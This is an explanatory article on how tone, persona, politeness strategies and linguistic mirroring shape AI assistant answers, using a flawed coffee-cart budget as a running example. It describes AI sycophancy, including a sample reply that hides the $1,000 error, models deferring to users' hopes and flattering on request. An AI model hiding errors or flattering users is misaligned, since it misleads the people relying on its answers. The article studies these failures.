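# Conversational register and persona as channels of influence in AI assistant responses

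## What register, persona, style and substance mean

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next before its developer trains it further to act as a helpful conversation partner. People ask assistants about symptoms, contracts and family quarrels. The answers influence what they believe and do, partly through content and partly through manner, which may be formal or chatty, warm or flat, hedged or confident.

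Linguists, social psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied manner, but they use the same terms differently. "Style" alone has at least three meanings across these fields, so the terms need defining first.

### Register

A register is the variety of language that suits a situation and a relationship. The linguist Michael Halliday and two co-authors gave the classic account of it in 1964. They wrote that a speaker uses the same dialect all the time but switches among a range of registers to suit the occasion. Hasan (2014), in *Towards a paradigmatic description of context*, traces how Halliday's group sorted registers by three aspects of the situation. Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Mode is the channel, mainly speech or writing, and the part language plays in the activity. The third aspect is the relations among the participants, which the group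 called "style of discourse" and another linguist, Michael Gregory, renamed "tenor" in 1967.

When someone types a question about the side effects of a drug, the field is medicine and the mode is written chat. The tenor is still open, because the reply could sound like a leaflet, a consultant, or a friend who is a nurse. Most research on the manner of AI assistants concerns tenor, whatever the researchers call it. Halliday's group thought this dimension "unlikely ever to yield clearly defined, discrete registers", and half a century later Hasan judged that linguists in the same tradition still had no workable principles for classifying registers. "Formal" and "casual" are therefore best read as ranges on a scale.

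In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad analyze a register by describing its situation, finding the words and structures that are common across many texts from it, and explaining why those features suit the situation. For example, "I", "you" and questions are especially common in face-to-face conversation because two people are present and talking to each other about their own lives. Biber had earlier developed a way to measure such differences, using 67 linguistic features that tend to occur together along six dimensions, one of which runs from involved to informational language. A text's score on each dimension is a weighted sum of the features. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the same method to text that models write.

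Biber and Conrad use "style" more narrowly, for the aesthetic preferences of an author or period, which serve no particular function in the situation. Research on assistants needs a broader definition, but persona has to be defined first.

### Persona

A persona is the stable character that an assistant presents across its answers while it remains an AI assistant, whereas its register can change from one message to the next. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) count values and preferences as well as tone as parts of a persona. They trace it to design choices: the training data, the later fine-tuning, the written instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation (the system prompt), and the public documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

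A persona also differs from role-play of a named character, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable criterion. The researchers instructed three models to act as 275 roles, asked each role the same 240 questions, and had another model sort the replies. In a "fully role-playing" reply, the model takes on the role and does not mention being an AI, while in a "somewhat role-playing" reply it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes. A model told to be a lawyer would typically say that it was a language model and then offer legal advice. This lawyer is a persona, whereas a pirate captain with a name, a ship and no knowledge of computers is role-play.

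The default Assistant character is not fully separate from the roles a model plays. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the default in some conversations, particularly with users who are emotionally vulnerable or who press the model to reflect on its own workings, so its stability is a matter of degree. The default also does not disappear during role-play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) analyzed a model's internal activity and found that four role-play characters kept a substantial core of Assistant features, while story-writing lacked that core. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared what characters did at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories with what the same models did without the character. In about three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Experiments on role-play therefore provide indirect evidence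 about assistants.

### Style and substance

Substance means the claims, verdicts and recommendations in an answer, and their stated degree of certainty. Style means any feature that can change without changing the substance. Contractions, greetings and emoji are clear examples of style.

Suppose a user wants to open a coffee cart, shares a short business plan and asks whether the figures work. The plan predicts monthly sales of $4,800 and monthly costs of $1,200 for the pitch, $3,000 for wages and $900 for supplies. It gives the total cost as $4,100, which would leave a profit of $700. The correct total is $5,100, so the cart would lose $300 a month. Here are four possible replies.

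| | Error named | Error hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Thanks for sharing this! I'm happy to go through the figures with you. Your costs come to $5,100, not $4,100, so you'd lose $300 a month. The figures don't work yet." | "Thanks for sharing this! I'm happy to go through the figures with you. You'd make $700 a month, so the figures work." |
| **Neutral** | "The costs come to $5,100, not $4,100, so the cart would lose $300 a month. The figures do not work yet." | "The cart would make $700 a month, so the figures work." |

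The rows differ in style and the columns differ in substance. The two replies in the left-hand column are matched rewrites of each other, so if people react to them differently, a researcher can attribute the difference to style.

Researchers can produce such pairs in bulk. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had an OpenAI model rewrite each comment to be more receptive, meaning that it showed more clearly that the writer had considered the other person's view, whether or not the writer agreed with it. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, so manner can usually change without changing the verdict. But hedging helps make language receptive, and certainty is part of substance. Changing "you were wrong" to "I think you may have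 been wrong here" keeps the verdict but arguably loses some of the certainty.

Hedges are the hardest case for the test. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, recommends "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. People also use these words out of courtesy, to soften a correction they have no doubt about. This protects the listener's face, the public self-image that a blunt correction would threaten. If the assistant writes "I think the costs might come to $5,100", it may be certain of the sum, but the owner of the cart cannot tell that from the sentence and might well stick with $4,100. It is safer to count a hedge as substance whenever a reasonable reader would take it for doubt, even if it was only courtesy.

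Praise causes a different problem. "What a great plan!" is a judgment of the plan, even though it sounds like tone, and for the coffee cart that judgment is false. The warm replies in the table avoid this by thanking the user and offering help without commenting on the plan's quality. Real answers are seldom so careful, which makes it difficult to make an answer warmer without changing its claims.

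Emphasis can also affect what readers learn. An assistant could give the correct total in the ninth paragraph, after eight paragraphs about the logo, and many readers would miss the one thing they needed. Under a strict reading of the test, only the style has changed, because every claim is still there. OpenAI's Model Spec lists selective emphasis among the ways an assistant could steer a user. Where order or emphasis effectively hides a claim, it makes more sense to treat the claim as missing.

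Despite these borderline cases, the distinction is already used in practice. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adjust its tone and style to implicit cues in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction may override truthfulness and objectivity.

### Honesty, accuracy and two kinds of sycophancy

An answer is accurate if its claims match the facts. Honesty depends on whether the assistant means to mislead, so an assistant that adds up costs incorrectly and gives a user the wrong total is inaccurate but not dishonest. By default, OpenAI forbids an assistant to make intentionally untrue statements or to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The ban includes white lies. For example, if a user has cheated on a partner and asks about forgiveness, the assistant should not say that forgiveness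 is certain.

So nobody can tell from the text alone what went wrong in the right-hand column of the table. The model may have missed the error, or it may have detected the error and left it out, which would be dishonest.

Sycophancy is even harder to identify from a single answer. Substantive sycophancy is a change in the model's claim or verdict caused by the user's view or wishes, so detecting it requires a comparison. An experimenter could submit the coffee-cart plan twice, once as the user's own dream and once as a stranger's proposal, and see whether the model points out the error only when the plan is a stranger's. Isley and colleagues describe this design and another in which the experimenter first gets the model's opinion and then pushes back. A sycophantic model can still give accurate answers, since a model that always sides with the user is right whenever the user is.

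Social sycophancy is excessive protection of the user's self-image through validation, praise or indirectness, even if the verdict does not change. This definition depends on what counts as excessive. Isley and colleagues report broad agreement that substantive deference is bad, but whether validation is bad depends on the situation. Users also do not dislike all social sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a rating scale that separates excitement, which is associated with favourable impressions of the AI, from obsequiousness, which is not. The dispute over whether existing tests can distinguish social sycophancy from ordinary courtesy is discussed later.

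Warmth is a poor guide to substantive sycophancy. The neutral reply that hides the error contains no flattery, but it could still result from the model giving way to the user's hopes. Isley and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user likes a bad poem and asks whether the model likes it too. One of the sycophantic replies is a curt "I like the poem." In one of the independent replies, the model first says it can understand why the user likes the poem, then says that the poem has important flaws.

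### How readers judge an answer

A line of research from the 1990s known as "computers are social actors" found that a program's manner affects people. In one experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Although the participants knew it was a machine, they gave kinder ratings when they rated it on that computer than when they used a different one, much as they would spare the feelings of a person who asked to their face.

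In a model developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge one another largely on warmth, the impression that someone is friendly and means well, and competence, the impression that they are capable. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied both in a chatbot. Going from the lowest to the highest competence level raised people's trust ratings by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the same step in warmth raised them by 0.6. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on them. Only 58 people, most of them young, took part in this arm of the study. The chatbot's instructions covered the content of its replies as well as their tone, so the large effect of competence on trust is not an effect of style alone.

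The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is an influential account of when manner sways a judgement that ought to rest on content. A person on the central route weighs the arguments, while a person on the peripheral route relies on cues, such as whether the source seems expert or likeable. Motivation and ability decide which route dominates, and most real cases fall somewhere between the two. In a well-known test, students listened to a recorded message in favour of a compulsory final exam. The quality of the arguments counted for more when the exam might apply to them, and the expertise of the source counted for more when it would start only years later. The coffee-cart owner who redoes the addition is on the central route, so a friendly opening should matter little. Someone who is tired or cannot check the sum has little but cues to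 go on.

It is not always clear which route a chatbot's persuasion takes. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which chatbots often changed more minds on political issues than professional human debaters did, by producing large quantities of factual claims and reasoning. Readers may have weighed that material, but they may also have taken the quantity as a sign of expertise.

Researchers measure the results in several ways that are easy to confuse. Perceived credibility is how believable and expert a reader judges a source to be, whether or not the source is accurate. Trust is a willingness to depend on the source, which most studies measure by asking people about it. Persuasion is a change in what the reader believes. Reliance is following the advice in an actual decision, so it is the outcome that can cost the reader money. The cart owner might find the assistant credible, say that they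 trust it, accept that the costs come to $5,100, and still sign the lease because they have already told everyone about the cart. Many people do the opposite and follow a tool they say they do not trust. A rise in one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that the others have risen.

### Three causal paths

Manner can influence a person by three routes, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

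The assistant's style can affect the reader's judgement. A researcher can test this by keeping the substance fixed, varying the style and measuring how people respond. Matched rewrites are well suited to this. For example, the researcher could show some cart owners the warm reply that names the error, show others the neutral version, and compare how many in each group change the plan.

The assistant's persona can affect what it says. To measure this effect in the model, a researcher gives the same plan containing an error to a model with a warm persona and to one with a neutral persona, and counts how often each names the error. A difference between them is a difference in substance, even if the developer only meant to adjust the tone. Isley and colleagues found that simply telling models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential. Deference did not increase when they first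 anchored the model to its own independent judgement, so developers can break the link.

The user's wording can affect the answer. Two users might ask about the same plan, one writing formally and the other in lower case with three exclamation marks, or one sounding hopeful and the other sceptical. Some of the resulting changes are harmless, such as when the assistant picks up the user's casual tone, which linguists call convergence. A change in the assistant's verdict on the plan is more serious. OpenAI says that for objective questions, the facts in the answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

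In a conversation, all three happen at once. The hopeful user writes warmly, the model answers warmly and perhaps less critically, and this encourages the user to write back even more warmly. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone which of the three caused the harm.

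## Politeness theory and the cost of softening a message

An assistant that points out the $1,000 error in the coffee-cart plan may save the owner from a bad lease, but it also tells them that they got a simple sum wrong. Politeness theory describes how people handle this kind of conflict by softening unwelcome messages, and a later mathematical version helps show how much information they give up by doing so.

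### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman described the idea of face in a 1955 essay, which *Interaction Ritual* (1967) reprints. Face is the good image of themselves that people claim when they deal with others, and it lasts only as long as the others go along with it. If a bank manager finds a mistake in a customer's accounts, the customer loses face, and both will usually try to smooth it over. The manager has a selfish reason to help, since anyone can make a mistake and need the same favour.

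In *Universals in language usage* (1978), Brown and Levinson turned this idea into a theory of how people choose their words. They later reissued the work as the book *Politeness* (1987). They divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. A face-threatening act endangers one or both. Corrections mainly threaten positive face, because they imply that the person got something wrong. Requests and unasked-for advice mainly threaten negative face, because they press the person to do something. A refusal can threaten both. Assistants perform these acts constantly when they correct, advise and refuse.

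### Five ways to handle a correction

In politeness theory, a speaker who is about to threaten someone's face has five options. They can state the message plainly (bald on record), add friendliness and approval (positive politeness), add apologies and hedges (negative politeness), hint at it in a way they could later deny (off record), or say nothing. Here is the coffee-cart correction in each version.

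| Strategy | What the assistant writes | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "The costs come to $5,100, not $4,100, so the cart would lose $300 a month." | Everything | Nothing |
| Positive politeness | "You've listed each cost separately, which makes this easy for us to fix! They come to $5,100, not $4,100, so the cart would lose $300 a month." | Everything | Nothing |
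| Negative politeness | "Sorry to be picky, but I think the costs might come to $5,100, not $4,100, in which case the cart could lose $300 a month." | The error and the figures | The certainty |
| Off record | "It's easy to slip up when adding several costs together." | A hint that something may be wrong | The correct total, the loss and the certainty |
| No correction | "Here are some names for the cart." | Nothing | Everything |

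The friendly version's only drawback is its extra length, provided that the compliment is true. In the negatively polite version, the hedges make the claim sound less certain, but the apology is harmless. "Sorry to be picky, but the costs come to $5,100" would be polite and just as certain as the blunt version. The hint is much riskier, because wording that lets the speaker deny having criticised anyone also makes the criticism easy to miss.

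*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check of whether politeness changes a message's meaning. A language model rewrote remarks by AI agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse one another and vote out suspects. It used each of the four spoken strategies, with instructions to preserve the content and the certainty. Two researchers then judged whether the meaning had survived. Both thought it had in 12 of 13 negatively polite rewrites and 11 of 13 positively polite ones, but in only 1 of 13 hints. The samples are tiny and the researchers often disagreed about what counted as a loss of meaning, but these limits probably don't explain a gap of 12 to 1. Experimenters who need rewrites with the same meaning can use compliments and careful courtesy, but hints usually change the meaning.

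### Distance, power and imposition

Brown and Levinson also proposed a formula for how serious a threat to face is:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is the weight of the threat, S is the speaker and H is the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The theory predicts that speakers will choose more cautious strategies for heavier threats. Asking a friend for a pen weighs far less than asking for a loan from a chief executive one has never met.

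It is hard to choose these values for an assistant. Suppose that each term runs from 1 to 5 and that correcting someone's addition has an R of 2. If the assistant resembles a new employee writing to the boss, D might be 4 and P might be 5, which gives a weight of 11 and predicts plenty of apology. If it resembles an old friend who is an accountant, D and P might both be 1, which gives a weight of 4 and predicts a direct correction such as "you've added this up wrong."

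Power and distance, two of the factors in politeness theory, are both hard to judge between a user and an assistant. The user gives the orders, can end the conversation at any moment and may rate the answer afterwards, which suggests that the user has power over the assistant. But a user with a worrying symptom may depend on the assistant's knowledge, much as patients depend on doctors, who correct them freely. The developer also sets rules that the user cannot change. An assistant without memory of earlier conversations starts each one as a stranger, yet people tell it things that they would not tell their friends.

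Politeness theory cannot settle the values of social distance (D) and power (P) for an assistant, because they depend on what speaker and hearer both assume about their relationship. An outsider can't look these assumptions up, and they change with the situation. Through long practice, people have come to share assumptions about how to talk with doctors, waiters and neighbours, but not yet with assistants. The theory also assumes that the speaker has a face to protect, which is doubtful for a program. In practice, developers choose the values when they choose a persona. Choosing a chummy persona amounts to setting D low, even if the developers don't know the formula.

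Models' politeness varies with the setting. Li and colleagues found that 88% of the face-threatening remarks between their agents were bald on record, whatever role the agent was playing. The true share may be somewhat lower, since the model that labelled the remarks was bad at spotting hints in another dataset. Even so, the agents were far blunter with one another than models are when they give feedback to a person.

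### A speaker with competing goals

The formula for W predicts roughly how cautious a speaker will be, but not which words they will choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model that does. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. She may want to inform Bob, to make him feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. The model gives each thing she could say a score, called its utility:

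U(w) = ω₁ ln P(s | w) + ω₂ E(w) + ω₃ ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Here w is what Ann says and s is her true rating of the poem. P(s | w) is the probability Bob assigns to that rating after hearing her, so the first term falls when her words mislead him. E(w) is the number of hearts Bob now expects, which represents how good he feels. φ is the mixture of motives Ann would like Bob to see in her, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness, and P(φ | w) is how likely he finds that mixture. C(w) is a small penalty for longer sentences. The three ω values are weights for how much Ann cares about each goal.

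In the model, Bob knows that people are sometimes just being nice. If Ann says "amazing", he cannot tell whether the poem is excellent or she is being kind. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly sure that it was, because she would not say that to be kind. "It wasn't terrible" leaves him less certain about the poem, but it makes Ann seem honest and considerate.

Here is an example for a poem that deserves zero hearts. It uses invented beliefs for Bob and omits the penalty for using more words, but its weights are those Yoon and colleagues estimated for people trying to be both informative and kind: 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation.

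| What Ann says | Bob's probability for zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is both honest and kind | Utility | Utility without self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.68 | −0.03 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.50 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.10 | −2.05 | −0.47 |

For "It wasn't terrible", the utility is 0.36 × ln 0.20 + 0.11 × 1.3 + 0.54 × ln 0.50, or −0.81. This is the highest of the three, so Ann is most likely to choose it. She does not always pick the best option, because the model makes the probability of each sentence proportional to exp(αU), where α measures how consistent she is. She would choose "It wasn't terrible" 58% of the time with α at 1 and 91% of the time with α at 3. The last column uses the weights that the researchers estimated when they removed self-presentation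 from the model (0.54 for informing and 0.46 for kindness). With these weights, the blunt answer has the highest utility.

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States such scenarios. The participants chose between "was" and "wasn't", and then between "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". When the work was bad, those trying to be both informative and kind used more negation than those with only one of these goals. The full model explained 97% of the variance in the choices, and a version without self-presentation explained 92%. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for phrases like "wasn't terrible" about the worst work.

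Self-presentation also had the largest weight under every goal, including when people were only trying to be kind. This suggests that much of politeness is about looking like a decent person. Two goals may still be enough in milder cases. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes models in which "not bad" is the best choice for a speaker who weighs only informativeness and the listener's happiness. Ann also had only eight sentences to choose from, while a real friend could have praised a specific part of the poem, such as the second stanza.

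### Fitting the model to language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with ratings from one to five stars instead of hearts. They presented each scenario in three ways: as a question about what someone else would say, as a user's request for advice on what to say, and with the model itself as the speaker. They then found the weights and the value of φ that made the equation's polite speaker best match each model's choices.

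They also compared models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first, on a low or medium budget. The reasoning models seemed more concerned with informing. Their φ was about 0.2 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between the two budgets. Reasoning may not have caused the increase, because the models that answered immediately were different products, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o rather than o4-mini, and other changes in training could explain it. All of these models are now several generations old.

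Instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both, the models shifted in recognisable directions, and further than people given the same goals. The instruction to make someone feel good rather than inform them lowered φ sharply towards kindness and raised the weight on self-presentation, while the weights on informing and on actual kindness were both low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, in which a speaker works hard at seeming kind but cares little whether the listener learns anything or feels better. People trying to be kind put more weight on actual kindness, at 0.31.

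The label "sycophancy" needs some care here. The pattern appeared when the researchers asked for flattery, not by default, and nobody in the scenarios expressed a view that the model could give way to. What they measured is closer to telling white lies on request than to substantive sycophancy. It is also hard to separate kindness from the appearance of kindness when "It was amazing" serves both, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a model this complex can make the weights difficult to estimate reliably. They suggest trying the method on models that researchers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic. (The sycophancy benchmark ELEPHANT, discussed later, uses face in a different way, by looking for answers that protect it too much.)

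The same researchers trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, on data about which answers raters prefer. Data that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data. A developer who wants a franker assistant may therefore be working against tendencies the model had before this training began.

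### How models' politeness differs from people's

Multiple-choice answers give limited evidence of manner, so Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and models write their own replies. They collected replies to Yoon and colleagues' scenarios from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They used language models to label the politeness strategies in each reply, then checked every label by hand.

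Both people and models paid more compliments as the work got better, but people mostly stopped hedging when they had something nice to say, while the models kept hedging. In one scenario, the speaker wanted to give informative feedback on a poem worth two hearts out of three. A person wrote, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model replied that it had liked most of the poem but that there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places." The poet could easily infer a rating lower than two hearts from the model's reply. Zhao and Hawkins raise this risk, although they did not test how readers interpreted the replies.

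The models' habits also had advantages. When the goal was to be both informative and kind about a poem worth zero hearts, a person called the poet talented and promised that more effort would make the poem superb. The model's feedback included praise for the effort, followed by criticism of the rhythm and flow, which gave the poet something specific to fix.

When another 156 people compared human and model replies, they preferred the model's 66% of the time. It is not clear why, since the preferred and rejected replies used almost the same mixture of politeness strategies, and a classifier trained to tell them apart was right only 54% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the evaluators paid little attention to the speaker's goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Their guess fits the finding that the preference for models was strongest when the goal was to inform, which is when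 people tend to be blunt about bad work. If they are right, a preference for the softer reply is poor evidence that it served the speaker's goal better.

### Objections to the theory

Brown and Levinson claimed that their model was universal, based on a detailed study of three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. According to Lim's *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, this claim has attracted more criticism than any other part of the theory.

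Some of the best-known criticism came from Japanese linguists. Yoshiko Matsumoto pointed out that even a remark like "today is Saturday" has a plain, a polite and a very polite form in Japanese, and the speaker must choose one. The remark threatens nobody's face, so the choice cannot be meant to soften a threat. Sachiko Ide called this kind of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment, in which social rules require speakers to show that they know their place in relation to the listener. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, contrasts politeness as a strategic device with politeness as social indexing, which marks how people stand towards each other.

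A defender of the theory can reply that the formula already includes distance and power, and that honorifics are a form of negative politeness that has become part of the grammar. That might explain where the forms came from, but not why people need them even to mention the day of the week. The objection is weaker where a message threatens face and the speaker can choose how to word it, as when an assistant corrects someone. It still implies that an assistant writing in Japanese has no neutral register, because every sentence marks its relationship with the user.

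The British linguist Geoffrey Leech argued that there was no absolute divide between East and West, and that cultures mostly give different weight to similar values. His last article, *Politeness: West and East*, examines how well his theory fits other languages, mainly Russian.

Scholars such as Gino Eelen and Richard Watts raised a different objection, that politeness lies in the hearer's judgement and not in the speaker's choice of strategy. An apologetic hedge may strike one reader as considerate and another as slippery. The results from Zhao and Hawkins support this, because the strategies in a reply were such poor predictors of whether people would prefer it. Dimitrova-Galaczi proposes separating the everyday sense of politeness from the theoretical term, which would resolve part of the dispute. Researchers can then use the strategies to describe an assistant's wording and ask readers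 separately how polite they find it.

The cultural objection matters in practice for assistants, because their advice tends to follow the norms of English-speaking countries. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors, and the documented norm is to point them out indirectly. When the prompt did not name a country, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to 7 to 9 points.

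The situations cover much more than politeness, including when to open a present, and the researchers measured the advice models gave, not how the models addressed people. But evidence on politeness in particular supports the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models' defaults as Anglophone and direct, and reports that models score more than 40% below native speakers on *taarof*, the Persian etiquette in which people may refuse an offer several times before accepting it. This does not contradict the finding that models hedge too much, since Zhao and Hawkins recruited their participants in the United States and Britain, and a model can be too guarded for people there while being too direct for people elsewhere.

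Telling a model about local customs helps only if the information is right. Arif and colleagues named the country but added a false norm, for example that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. Only 16% to 43% of the answers then matched the real norm, and all three models did worse than when they had no information about the country.

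## Accommodation theory and mirroring in logged conversations

Communication accommodation theory explains how people change how they speak in response to each other. For example, an assistant might drop capital letters because the coffee-cart owner types without them. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing the theory in the early 1970s, after noticing that people shift their accents to suit the person they are talking to.

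### Why people adjust to each other

Speakers can converge, diverge or maintain their way of speaking. A Glaswegian who softens their accent in a London job interview is converging towards the interviewer's speech. If the interviewer jokes about Scots and the Glaswegian's accent gets stronger, they are diverging. Keeping the same accent whatever the interviewer does is maintenance.

People converge mainly to be liked or to be understood, and *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) adds reducing social distance as another motive. Divergence can show which group the speaker belongs to or create distance from the other person, as when a doctor becomes more technical with a patient who has questioned the diagnosis. Maintenance can also express loyalty to a group, but sometimes the speaker just sees no reason to change.

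In some early experiments, people matched a computer's language more closely than another person's, perhaps because they wanted to be understood. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), participants believed these computers were limited, so they stuck to words the machine had already used. People should have less reason to do this with a fluent assistant. The same review describes a recent spoken experiment in which people matched a partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial.

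Speakers can also adjust too far, which the theory calls over-accommodation. For example, a nurse might talk to an alert 80-year-old slowly, in a sing-song voice, and ask how "we" are feeling today. The nurse may mean well, but is adjusting to a stereotype of old people, and the patient may find it patronising. Over-accommodation can also seem insincere. A user who types one "lol" and gets back a paragraph of slang might suspect mockery. Whether an adjustment has gone too far depends on how the listener takes it, so readers can't judge it from the words alone.

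People may also converge without any social motive. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers phoned shops and asked "At what time does your shop close?" Shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock", apparently because they had just heard the word "at", an effect psychologists call priming. The paper also reports convergence in about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts, across all nine classes of small words examined. A screenwriter gains no approval when one character echoes another, so convergence seems to be part of how people think conversations sound.

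A language model could likewise reproduce convergence as a pattern in its training text, with nothing resembling the wish to be liked.

### Two ways to measure mirroring

Researchers usually measure convergence on function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. People rarely notice how often they use them, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do. One common measure is language style matching. For a single class of words, the score is:

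LSM = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. If articles make up 3% of a user's words and 6% of an assistant's, the score is 1 − 3/9.0001, or 0.67. Researchers average the scores for several classes to get an overall figure.

Suppose the user's rate of article use rises to 4% while the assistant's stays at 6%. The score rises to 0.80. It also rises to 0.80 if the user stays at 3% and the assistant drops to 4.5%. The formula treats the two speakers alike, so it shows that they have become more similar but not which of them changed. It also gives a perfect score of 1 to two messages that contain no articles.

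Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a measure that depends on the order of messages:

Conv(B → A) = P(B's reply has the feature | A's message had it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

The first term is the chance that B uses the feature right after A has used it. The second is B's overall rate of use, and subtracting it keeps frequent use alone from counting as accommodation. A negative result indicates divergence.

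For example, suppose a user sends 11 messages in a chat, the assistant sends 10 replies, and a researcher counts quantifiers, which are words like "some" and "many". Four of the user's first 10 messages contain a quantifier, and so do three of the assistant's replies to those four. Five of all 10 replies contain one, so the assistant's score is 3/4 − 5/10, or 0.25. Two of the user messages that follow those five replies contain a quantifier, as do four of the user's last 10 messages, so the user's score is 2/5 − 4/10, or 0. In this chat, only the assistant mirrors the other's use of quantifiers.

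The measure works badly when one side uses a feature all the time. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) points out that B's score cannot exceed 1 minus the share of A's messages that contain the feature. If every assistant reply contains an article, the user's score for articles is 0 whatever the user writes, because there are no replies without articles for comparison. This is a problem for chat logs because long replies contain nearly every class of function word.

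### ChatGPT and its users in eight languages

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied the asymmetric measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The study sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: Chinese, English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Each conversation had two to ten exchanges. Blevins scored up to nine classes of function words, depending on the language, and the 100 most frequent nouns, chosen where possible from nouns with a synonym.

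For comparison, the study used two sets of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains written conversations about everyday life. The Ubuntu corpus contains support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The English results were as follows.

| Who is adjusting | Function words, average | Negation alone | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
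| People in DailyDialog | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| Ubuntu users asking for help | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| Ubuntu users giving help | .020 | .011 | .103 |

A noun score of .442 means that, averaged over the nouns, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun when the user had just used it. For function words, the average increase was about 7 points.

ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its average score for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, while the users' average ranged from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian. For nouns, ChatGPT scored between .360 and .590 and users between .107 and .144. The high Italian figure warrants some caution because the Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine classes, and one of those five, quantifiers, had an unusually high score of .337.

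The scores showed no consistent trend as conversations went on. Blevins tested 32 combinations of language, speaker and type of word, and found a significant change in 10, some upward and some downward. In Russian, both sides matched each other's function words more over time, while in Portuguese both matched them less.

Blevins concludes that people accommodate ChatGPT much as they would another person, while ChatGPT "over-converges", meaning that it scores above human levels. Blevins did not ask users whether the mirroring felt patronising or false, so the result is not evidence of over-accommodation in Giles's sense. People can also match an assistant's function words at a normal rate and still be less polite to it than to a person. In a comparison of customer-service conversations, which Chen and colleagues cite in a paper discussed below, people's opening messages were 14.5% less polite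 when they wrote to a language model than when they wrote to a person.

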